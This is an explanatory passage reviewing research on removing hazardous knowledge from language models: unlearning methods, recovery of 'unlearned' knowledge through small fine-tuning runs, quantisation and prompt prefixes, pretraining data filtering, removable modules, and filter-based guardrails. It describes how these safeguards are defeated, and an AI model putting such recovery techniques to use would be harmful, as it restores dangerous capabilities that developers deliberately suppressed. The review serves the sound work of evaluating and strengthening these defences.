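After unlearning with RMU, training a model on ten examples about other subjects brought back knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Those examples could not have taught the model this knowledge, so it must have remained in the weights. RMU hid it less durably than ordinary refusal training did. NPO held up somewhat better but lowered the model's MMLU score by six points. Training on 1,000 unrelated examples restored the knowledge fully under all three methods.

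### Recovery by rounding

Unlearned knowledge can also return without any attack. To save memory, companies often store a model's weights with less precision, which is known as quantisation. A simple method divides a block of weights into steps of size

Δ = (largest weight in the block) / 2^(*N*−1)

where *N* is the number of bits, and rounds each weight to the nearest step. Suppose the largest weight is 0.8, and unlearning has moved another weight from 0.42 to 0.39. With four bits the step is 0.1, so both values become 0.4 and the change disappears. With eight bits the step is 0.00625, and the two values stay apart.

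Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, is especially likely to undo unlearning because developers keep unlearning's changes to the weights small to protect the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods with a retain term, which penalises the loss of other knowledge, on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they should have forgotten before quantisation and 83% after four-bit quantisation.

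Later results show that quantisation doesn't always restore unlearned knowledge. Fan and colleagues did find recovery with NPO on the Harry Potter material, where four-bit quantisation raised the score for remembered knowledge from 2.1 to 30.3. With RMU the same score fell from 24.4 to 8.2, though the model also lost more than half of what it should have kept. On WMDP, quantisation didn't reverse the unlearning for either method, and NPO's accuracy stayed at 28% at every precision. *KUDA* (2026), which presents another method that alters internal representations, also reports no evident recovery after quantisation. Developers can therefore test for this kind of recovery and sometimes avoid it, whereas relearning has been much harder to prevent.

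### The evidence from November 2026

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test of these methods. The two researchers, at the AI company Reflection, looked for a method that a developer could apply to a finished model, that would withstand an attacker who had the weights, and that would leave related skills intact. They tested models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, mainly geography, film directors and the programming language Perl. None of the methods they tested met all three requirements.

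Training a model to refuse is a way to suppress information rather than remove it. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained to refuse questions about 159 geographical facts, and to name a wrong place if the refusals were stripped away. It refused all 159 questions. But when a much smaller model proposed possible answers and the trained Qwen model judged each with yes or no, it picked the right one in 90.8% of the cases where the list contained it, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

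The facts were clearly still there, but this was a poor way to extract them. Across all 159 facts, including those where the list lacked the right answer, Qwen chose correctly 83.7% of the time, while the small model's majority answer was correct 85.2% of the time. Proud and Fram also admit they had looked at some of these facts while planning the experiment.

Proud and Fram then applied RMU, an actual unlearning method, to geography, with 24 combinations of settings on two models. It did no better. Edits at the deepest layer reduced how often the models ranked the right completion of a sentence first, to between 47% and 60%. But when asked to judge each candidate answer with yes or no, the same models still gave the true answer the highest probability of "yes" for every fact tested, so the facts were still recoverable. All 24 versions also damaged the models' other abilities beyond the limits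 Proud and Fram had set.

Skills such as programming broke down differently under unlearning. Proud and Fram tried to remove Perl from Qwen3-8B while keeping Python and Bash, and they judged success by running the programs the model wrote. When they applied RMU to all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems solved fell slowly from 0.939 to 0.455, then dropped to 0.114 within six training steps.

Such a cliff makes it hard for a developer to know when to stop unlearning. Stopping a few steps early leaves much of the skill in place, and stopping late risks ruining related skills. Proud and Fram tried to stop five new runs at the right moment, but in three of them Bash suffered too much damage before Perl had fallen to its target level. The cliff was observed in a single run on 33 problems, which isn't enough to show how often cliffs occur. A model that can't write working Perl may also still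 have the knowledge but be unable to express it.

Editing a single layer did less damage. All five runs stayed within the damage limits and reached the target, which was to remove only about half of the model's Perl ability. Training on eight examples then restored at least half of what each model had lost. Eight examples could hardly have taught that much Perl from scratch, so the edit had probably left most of the skill in place.

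Rounding also affected these experiments. Researchers usually train a model in a precise number format and release it in a coarser one, bf16, which can erase any change smaller than about 0.2 to 0.4% of a weight. In one comparison, unlearning lowered the log-probability of correct Perl programs 2.3 to 7.2 times as much in the training copy as in the saved bf16 copy. A developer who tests only the training copy may therefore release a model on which unlearning had much less effect. The same rounding erased most of the recovery from the gentlest attacks but almost none of the recovery from stronger ones, so it does not protect against those.

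Knowing exactly where a model stores a fact would help in removing it. Yona and colleagues found neurons for individual people and places, which suggests that locating facts this precisely may be possible. Proud and Fram tried four methods for locating knowledge before deleting it, but none gave a clear advantage. One lowered accuracy on film directors from 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.70 before it damaged neighbouring facts. Ordinary RMU lowered it by about 0.70, though without a check on what else it damaged. With another method, the deleted knowledge was harder to recover than with RMU, but the same was true of several edits at randomly chosen places.

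Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning applied to a finished model isn't currently enough by itself to justify releasing a dangerous open-weight model. This seems right, but the evidence comes from small models and harmless subjects. Geography may be especially hard to unlearn because facts like the capital of Canada appear in countless documents, while a rare laboratory technique might be easier to isolate. Several experiments were exploratory or used the same problems to choose an edit and to evaluate it. However, the attacks were limited in size, so larger ones might have recovered the knowledge that didn't return.

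### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Multiple-choice tests can understate the harm unlearning does. Fan and colleagues asked twelve unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B the WMDP questions again, but let them write their own answers, and measured how often an answer implied the correct one. The original model scored 0.70, RMU 0.16 and NPO 0.02.

NPO's lower score is weak evidence of better forgetting, because the model had partly lost the ability to write and would reveal fewer secrets for that reason alone. In answer to one question, it wrote a meaningless string over and over. Fan and colleagues judge its results on multiple-choice tests of general ability comparable overall to those of methods such as RMU, although on MMLU alone it scored 46% and RMU 60%. It did substantially worse at following instructions and solving mathematics problems in its own words. RMU struck the best balance of the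 twelve methods, although its answer to the same question was also nonsense.

Unlearning is most likely to cause damage close to its target, and a retain set of general encyclopedia articles won't reveal it. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore measured three kinds of text separately: the hazardous material, legitimate material from the same field, and general text. They estimated how much unlearning had changed the sensitivity of the model's predictions to its weights. For RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, the change was 7.05% on the hazardous material, 6.04% on the legitimate material, and 0.24% on general text. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error.

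The model's perplexity supports the same conclusion. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is choosing, so a higher value means that the model predicts the text less well. RMU raised perplexity by a factor of about 10,000 on the hazardous material and left it unchanged on general text, but it also raised it by a factor of about 100 on the legitimate material. A biologist might therefore find the model useless, even though a customer who uses it for correspondence would notice no change. Three of the other methods changed the model so little that Ataee and Triantafillou classed them as having done nothing.

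Filters have a similar difficulty with biology, but a developer can retrain a classifier in response to complaints, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Damage to the weights affects every user and is harder to undo selectively.

### Claims of lasting removal

Several groups say they have made unlearning more durable. The most convincing evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who began by showing why changing a model's answers is not enough. They trained some small models on English and Korean, and others on English alone. Then they trained a bilingual model to imitate an English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it.

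Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, passes on the abilities the teacher uses in those outputs but not its unused abilities. A network with random starting weights, trained to imitate an English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. A developer can therefore suppress an ability in one model and distil the result into a new one.

Starting from random weights takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried partially damaging the suppressed model and then repairing it by distillation. The more they damaged it, the more durable the removal was and the more computing it took. At the strongest setting, the removal was as durable as with retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80% as much computing. Those results come from small models and from tasks such as forgetting Korean or multiplication. On WMDP, with the larger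 Gemma-2-2B, the method slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and some other methods achieved a similar balance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to having done too little distillation, which is plausible but untested.

Claims for methods that need less compute are harder to assess. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) makes one of the strongest claims, that its method effectively prevents the recovery of knowledge seen after ordinary NPO. The evidence comes from testing Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions after different amounts of further training on the hazardous material. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that, in three models, knowledge removed by its method, JensUn++, doesn't resurface after later training on harmless material. That would fix an embarrassing failure from 2024, but an attacker could also train the model on harmful material.

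Other papers claim only to delay the recovery of unlearned information. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compared methods that had all brought a model down to about 40% on WMDP. With the paper's own method, the model generally recovered more slowly under strong attacks, a result the paper calls "delayed rather than prevented recovery". *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) similarly reports slower relearning than gradient ascent or NPO on TOFU, but its method falls short of retraining. *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.970 out of 1 on one TOFU task, where the next best method scored 0.828, but it also did worse when the researchers trained the model on the forget set again.

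There is good reason to be cautious about the stronger claims until outsiders have attacked the models, because a defence's inventors may not have tried the attacks that would break it. RepNoise, an earlier method, was designed specifically to resist harmful fine-tuning. But when Deeb and Roger tried a wider range of training settings than usual, they recovered as much accuracy from a RepNoise model as from the original.

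Slow relearning is also not the same as removal. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied unlearning to a model that had never seen the facts to be unlearned. When they then trained it on those facts, its score rose from 0.112 to 0.326 with NPO and from 0.032 to 0.257 with RMU. The model was learning the facts for the first time, not recovering hidden knowledge. Li and colleagues propose to block such learning by "sealing" the parts of the network through which the training signal would flow, and report stronger resistance than with ordinary unlearning.

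Removing information from a model's weights also does not necessarily make it slow to relearn. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives mathematical examples in which the weights contain no information about a dataset, but one training step is enough to acquire it. A developer concerned about personal data mainly wants removal, since an attacker who already has someone's phone number gains nothing by teaching it to the model. A developer concerned about weapons also wants relearning to be slow, because an attacker can train the model on available textbooks and papers.

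For that second purpose, unlearning a finished model currently adds little. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in and measured how much medical text a model needed to catch up with one trained on everything. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 0.10 million tokens when they had only left medical documents out of its training. Applying RMU afterwards raised this to 0.15 million. Repeatedly suppressing medical knowledge during the original training raised it to 2.09 million, more than 20 times the amount needed after leaving the documents out alone, and this advantage grew with model size. Still, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's original training tokens.

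Before releasing a model, developers may at least be able to estimate how easily further training would undo its unlearning. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measured how accessible the forgotten knowledge remained inside unlearned models. Models in which it was more accessible tended to need fewer training steps to recover it, with a correlation of −0.70. The measure indicates how vulnerable a model is overall but doesn't identify which facts will return.

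### What unlearning is still good for

Reducing accidental disclosure is probably the best use of today's methods. Ordinary users never retrain a model, so suppression is enough for this purpose, provided that simple rewordings don't bring the information back. (Whether it satisfies someone who has a legal right to deletion is a separate matter.)

Unlearning also needs no further computing or maintenance once it is finished, whereas a filter uses computing power on every exchange and needs maintenance. An unlearned model can run on a laptop or in a hospital's own data centre, where the developer cannot enforce a filter.

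If the weights leak, unlearning gives some protection against people who can't or won't train a model, which may include many who would download it out of curiosity. It gives very little protection against anyone who knows how to train one. Any protection is likely to be brief once the weights are public, because one capable person can restore the knowledge and share the retrained model.

Unlearning is more useful to a company that keeps its weights secret, since attackers who can only send prompts can't retrain the model (unless the company sells fine-tuning). Prompt attacks can still succeed. Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to 53.9% by adding text before the questions, although they used the weights to find that text. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may require only making information hard enough to reach, and that not every developer needs to meet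 the stricter standard of removal. Developers can't easily tell how hard is hard enough, since the 2024 attacks defeated models that had looked safe in earlier tests.

Unlearning also affects every user of the model. A developer can switch off a filter for a vetted virologist, but unlearning suppresses the knowledge for her too, along with some of the ordinary biology related to it. To serve her, the developer would have to keep a second model with the knowledge intact, and a thief would then target that model.

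## Is it better to keep the information out of training?

Unlearning is hard mainly because the information is already encoded in the model's weights. A developer can avoid this problem by leaving the relevant documents out of the training data. This means finding them among hundreds of millions of others and training a model from scratch on the rest.

### Finding the documents to leave out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a three-step filter that removes biological information from training data if it could help someone make a weapon. They used the material behind the WMDP test as a fairly harmless stand-in for that information.

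1. A language model read 24,453 documents on the subject and listed their key terms.
2. Software searched every training document for these terms and kept those with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 examples, read the remaining documents and decided which to drop.

The filter checked more than 400 million documents against a list of about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog summary of the same study. The word search cleared most of the documents, so the classifier needed less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

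The strong filter did not use the classifier. It removed every document with two or more terms, or 8 to 9% of the data. The weak filter used the classifier only in the last phase of training, where it removed about 5% of documents.

Many of the dropped documents were harmless. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report that the classifier caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

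Anthropic has tried a similar approach for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several ways of scoring documents. On artificial test documents, the best was a large model prompted with written rules. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without a filter. A much smaller classifier, fine-tuned on labelled examples, did better on its own. A filter's accuracy on test documents therefore does not reliably predict what knowledge the finished model will have.

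### What filtered models know

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. They had to change the WMDP test because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions. One of their stricter versions scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

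The models were then trained on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted learning it more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods applied after the original training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those methods but had no effect on the filtered models, which had no hidden knowledge to recover.

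Chen and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Their filter lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%. They call this a 33% reduction because they measure accuracy above guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code.

The choice of threshold probably explains part of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much data rather than too little, while Chen and colleagues chose a setting that preserved scores on the harmless tests. Chen's unfiltered model had also learned little about the subject. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

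Studies differ widely on how much longer a filtered model resists such training than an unlearned one. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. After filtering, the model needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 13 million after unlearning with RMU. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Leaving out whole documents made the largest model only 1.5 times as resistant as RMU did. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up on medicine after 0.1 million tokens. The subjects, models and definitions of catching up all differ, so the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* can't be taken as typical of filtering.

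Even that amount is small in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can train a model for 100 steps can almost certainly train it for thousands more. Good data may be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. That cost would stop many individuals but not a well-funded group.

### Leaving out tokens instead of documents

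Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so they could remove a document's sensitive parts and keep the harmless ones. In one version, a medical phrase stays in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. In the other, a placeholder replaces the phrase.

The second version had a much larger effect than dropping documents. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When documents were dropped instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

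After the same refusal training, the model with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. One might have expected the opposite, since a model that knows no medicine could have trouble recognising medical questions. The model trained without whole medical documents did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

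### What filtering misses and what it costs

Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some labels, even a slight increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, and a large enough model can still learn most harmless subjects from what is left. But in Rathi and Radford's experiments, such broad filtering lowered performance in all areas.

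A model can also learn from fragments left in its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French sentence. Some text may help a model with a forbidden task without mentioning the subject, and a classifier that looks for the subject will miss it. The model can still infer facts that follow from others, such as Lucy's trip to Washington.

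In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models got larger, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn from the few examples that the filter misses. Filtering also does not prevent a model from using information in its context.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. A private phone number is precise in this sense, but the developer has to recognise it as private before training, and the person concerned may not object until afterwards.

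A filter also drops some harmless text, and the model may be worse without it. Chen and colleagues found that when their filter was too strict, ordinary chemistry and biology suffered first. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that select for quality, not safety, and finds that using no filter can be best. Both safety studies replaced the dropped documents with other text or repeated some of what was left. This will be harder for developers who already use nearly all the good text they can find.

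Like unlearning, keeping information out of training also denies it to vetted users. Rathi and Radford suggest training the missing material back into a version for trusted users, which they expect to be reasonably cheap for a developer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of the material instead.

Filtering can't help with a model that already exists. If a developer discovers after training that the filter missed a collection of sensitive documents, it has to choose between unlearning them and retraining the model from scratch.

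### Separate modules for sensitive subjects

Another approach is to train on all the data and direct the sensitive knowledge into a part of the model that the developer can switch off. The main technique, gradient routing, controls which weights receive the gradient, the set of small adjustments that training computes from a batch of text.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, apply this in a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Each layer of a language model contains a large block of weights called an MLP, or multilayer perceptron. GRAM keeps this block as part of a shared core and adds a much smaller block for each sensitive subject. In the main experiment the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The output of the blocks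 in a layer is

*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*h*) + *m*₄*E*₄(*h*) + *m*₅*E*₅(*h*)

where *h* is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the large block and the other *E*s are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

The label on each batch determines which parts run and which parts learn.

| Batch | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, plus one random module in 20% of batches | Every part that runs |
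| Virology | The core and the virology module | The module always, the core in half the batches |

The other three subjects follow the same rule as virology. After training, the developer removes virology by setting its *m* to 0 in every layer, which requires no further training.

Letting virology batches update the core makes the separation less clean, but the model learns the subject better than it would if they never updated the core. Running a random module on some general text keeps the core from performing worse on general text whenever a module is switched on.

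### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure what a model knows about a subject by its loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct next token. Losses are hard to compare across subjects, so they convert them into a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record how its loss on each subject falls. If *t*(*ℓ*) is the training step at which the ordinary model reached a loss of *ℓ*, then

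compute ratio = *t*(loss of the tested model) / *t*(final loss of the ordinary model)

Suppose the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps, and a modular model with its virology module turned off predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did at step 6,000. The modular model's compute ratio on virology is then 6,000/10,000, or 0.6. Developers want a low ratio on the information they are trying to withhold and a ratio near 1 on everything else.

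Much of a model's early progress on virology papers comes from learning English and general science, so even a model that has never seen a virology paper scores well above 0 on this ratio. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the virology remains. Rathi and Radford's figure of 1/7,000 compares a filtered model with unfiltered models of different sizes rather than with stages of a single run, so it can't be read as a compute ratio.

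### One training run in place of five

A developer who filters needs five training runs to offer the core alone or with any one of the four subjects. GRAM needs only one run, which uses the same total computing as an ordinary run.

GRAM's results were close to those of filtering. In a preliminary test on children's stories, where topics such as alien encounters stood in for sensitive information, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep and 0.77 on those it was meant to lose, compared with 0.96 and 0.78 for filtering. GRAM also roughly matched filtering in the main experiment, which used 800-million-parameter models and real scientific papers.

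Roland and colleagues then compared models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping the core and virology and removing the other subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew. They trained the two largest sizes only once. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology score was unexpectedly high, which they attribute to a change in how they combined training batches, so that score is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

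Adapters trained afterwards on a model that had seen only the core data did about as well as GRAM in most of these tests. GRAM did better when several subjects were on at once. Its four modules allow 16 combinations, and switching on all four modules did not weaken any of them, although the model had never trained that way. The adapters interfered with one another, as they did for Jayaraman and colleagues. Modules would therefore be better for a researcher who needs both virology and cybersecurity.

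The evidence that removed knowledge stays removed is weaker. Roland and colleagues trained each model on about 0.5 million tokens of a removed subject, and GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering. O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues also used the same amount for every model size, so it was a smaller share of the larger models' original training data, which may partly explain why those models seemed more resistant.

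All these scores come from predicting text, and Roland and colleagues did not test whether a model with virology off could still answer a virologist's questions. They also did not give the models instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which could strengthen or weaken the separation. Five billion parameters is also far below the size of the leading models. They acknowledge these limits and add that using GRAM in a real product would take considerable engineering.

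### When half the labels are missing

GRAM had its clearest advantage over filtering when many labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering had to treat the unlabelled half as harmless, so the model learned the sensitive subjects from it. GRAM ran and updated every part of the model on unlabelled batches. With all four modules turned off after training, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and the other two methods scored 0.99.

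This is surprising, because nothing prevented the unlabelled virology papers from adjusting the core. The likely explanation is absorption, meaning that once labelled papers have made a module good at virology, unlabelled virology papers mostly adjust that module too.

Shilov and colleagues observed this directly with a related method, selective gradient masking. It reserves a few of the weights in each layer for the sensitive subject instead of adding modules. Text with a sensitive label can update only the reserved weights, and the model processes text labelled harmless with those weights switched off. Unlabelled text can update all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

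In one experiment, a 64-million-parameter model learned from children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the sensitive subject. Updates from unlabelled Spanish text went mostly to the reserved weights. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the reserved weights were removed, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens. This leakage shrank as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters. With filtering, by contrast, the model learns from everything the filter misses.

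Shilov and colleagues also used masking to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where articles on medicine or chemistry contain some biology that isn't labelled as biology. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary one, as did a model trained with a strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking was therefore as durable as the strict filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects. It needed about 5 to 6% more computing than ordinary training to learn general knowledge equally well.

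Tolerating missing labels matters in practice because nobody can check the labels on trillions of tokens. But the evidence comes from small models. For the test with half the labels, Roland and colleagues also changed the sizes of GRAM's core and modules, and they scored the model only with every module off. It is therefore unknown how well the model would serve a researcher with the virology module under those conditions.

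### Adding removable parts to a finished model

GRAM and selective gradient masking both require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move knowledge that a model had already learned into a removable part of the model.

Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In Qwen3.5, one of three models they tested, each layer has 256 experts. REX adds eight more per layer, copied from the experts used more for hazardous text than for general text. The model then trains on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text updates only the old ones, with the new ones turned off. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts. The developer then deletes those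 experts and uses RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains.

The table gives Qwen3.5's scores on the WMDP biology questions and on MMLU. The further training used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science material removed.

| Version of the model | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
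| The same, after further training | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Further training with the new experts in place, then deletion | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Deleting the experts removed only about a third of the model's advantage over random guessing. Most of the remaining drop came from RMU, which doesn't withstand further training well. This suggests that much of the hazardous knowledge stayed in the old weights, where the model had first learned it.

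The last two rows are important for anyone releasing an open-weight model. Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8%, which is much better than the 78.3% they measured for a model protected by RMU alone. But that result requires the developer to do the further training while the new experts are still in place to absorb the hazardous knowledge. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. In the test that matches their situation, accuracy returned to 63.0% even though the training data had nothing to do with biology, and an attacker would choose more relevant data.

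REX also reduces general ability more than its summary suggests. Jin and colleagues report that deleting the experts changes the MMLU score by less than three points, but they compare two versions of the altered model. After the deletion, the score is 5.2 points below the original model's, with most of the loss in biology and health. However, the developer can keep a full version for authorised users, which scored 81.7% on the biology questions after further training.

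### Access control or unlearning?

Switching off a module can be either access control or unlearning. If a company runs GRAM on its own servers and turns on the virology module only for vetted users, it is using access control. The knowledge still exists, and an administrator can grant or revoke access immediately. If the company deletes the module and publishes the remaining weights, it is using unlearning, because it has changed the trained model so that it no longer shows the knowledge. The two cases involve the same calculation but differ in who has the module.

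Modules could strengthen the boundary between public and vetted users when both use the same underlying weights, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A public user's jailbreak could expose only the virology knowledge that had leaked into the core, because the virology module would not be running. Someone with a stolen login could still use the module, as could a thief who copied everything on the server. Keeping the modules on separate machines could make them harder to steal.

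However, GRAM's separation is incomplete. Half the virology batches update the core that everyone uses, so GRAM has no proof of separation, unlike the adapters of Jayaraman and colleagues. Some leakage may be acceptable for virology but not for a payroll. For payroll records, separate adapters on a model that has never seen them are safer.

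## Which method does best on the same test?

Filters, unlearning and removable modules have mostly been evaluated on different tests, so comparing a filter's block rate with an unlearned model's WMDP score doesn't show which protects better. A few studies test prompts, filters and weight changes on the same questions. These studies come from unlearning research and use its tests, but a method counts as successful if it stops the unwanted answers, even if it leaves the weights unchanged.

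### A one-line prompt against fine-tuning

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning by fine-tuning did better than much simpler measures. They assumed a user who can only send ordinary questions and doesn't attempt a jailbreak.

In the Harry Potter test, an instruction before each of 300 questions told the model to answer as if it had never known the series. The instruction halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity with the books, as scored by GPT-4, but 20 steps of fine-tuning reduced it further. More capable models followed the instruction better, and GPT-4 with the instruction beat every fine-tuned Llama. The instruction also unexpectedly lowered Llama-2-7B's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense where guessing scores 25%, from 57.7% to 18.9%, while 120 steps of fine-tuning lowered it by only two points.

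On TOFU's questions about invented authors, the prompt changed nothing, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the answers. They used a second model to check whether each answer contained information about any author on the forget list. With 10% of the authors to forget and GPT-4 as the checker, the system withheld 92.2% of the answers it should have withheld and gave 99.5% of those it should have given. With Llama-2-7B as the checker, it withheld 92.5% but gave only 21.2%. Searching for the authors' names worked about as well as GPT-4, withholding 92% and giving 100%, because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author.

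On WMDP's biology questions, the prompt "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly" lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 48.7%, and a filter on the questions lowered it to 47.5%. RMU had lowered it to 31.2%, according to the paper that introduced the test. The filter therefore removed about 42% of the model's advantage over guessing, and RMU about 84%. However, the filter did much less harm to related knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 48.2% with the filter and to 25.9% with RMU.

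Thaker and colleagues describe the simple methods as comparable to fine-tuning. That is a fair description of the TOFU results, but on WMDP the filter preserved neighbouring subjects by suppressing considerably less of the target material.

### Unlearning without changing the weights

Four newer methods use more elaborate versions of the same idea. Each checks whether an exchange concerns material the model is meant to forget, and intervenes if it does. They are presented as unlearning methods, but they suppress the information without removing any of it from the weights.

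- **Blocking words.** Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, train a small classifier to recognise questions about the forget set. For a flagged question, the system finds the closest answer in the forget set and extracts its key phrases. As the model writes, the system discards any continuation that contains one of these phrases or a word too similar in meaning.
- **Correcting the answer.** Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, let the model write a draft. The system searches a list of forbidden facts for those closest to the draft, and a small adapter judges whether the draft reveals any of them. If it does, the model rewrites the answer. They call the method CURE.
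- **Redirecting activations.** Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, sort the forget set into groups by topic and average the model's activations for each group. When a question resembles one of the groups, the system turns the activations at one layer away from that group's direction without changing their overall size. The method is called GUARD-IT, and it is a different method from GUARD.
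- **Refusal rules.** Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, also group the forget set by topic, and a language model writes one readable rule for each group. If a question is close to one or more groups, a model reads their rules and decides whether to refuse. The rules can work as a separate filter or as part of the prompt that produces the answer.

The forbidden answers that blocking and correcting rely on are themselves sensitive, like a filter's block list. Turani and colleagues store vectors derived from the forget set and warn that these need protection too. Pan and Wang discard the original data and keep only the rules and each group's average vector. They say nobody can recover the samples from these, but that claim depends on the size of the groups. Their smallest forget set has 40 questions and they tested up to 40 groups, so an average could be the vector of a single question.

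### Forgetting and keeping

The comparison by Kim and colleagues is the easiest to interpret because it is based on what the model writes. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU, asked it 400 questions about the authors it was supposed to forget, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer revealed something nobody could guess from the question. The unprotected model leaked in 98.3% of its answers. A prompt telling it to know nothing about the subject reduced this to 58.5%, NPO to 8.5%, RMU to 4.0% and CURE to 2.3%.

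The test also measured how closely the model's answers about the other authors matched the correct ones. NPO cut this score from 0.995 to 0.486, while RMU lowered it only to 0.991. CURE did not lower it, because CURE returns the original draft whenever it finds no leak.

Pan and Wang found a similar pattern on WMDP with Qwen3-14B. Their rules, used as a filter, reduced biology accuracy from 79.6% to 27.1% and MMLU accuracy only from 74.7% to 73.1%. NPO reduced biology slightly further, to 26.3%, but it also reduced MMLU to 25.1%, about what random guessing would give. RMU did worse than the filter on both, with 46.1% on biology and 59.9% on MMLU.

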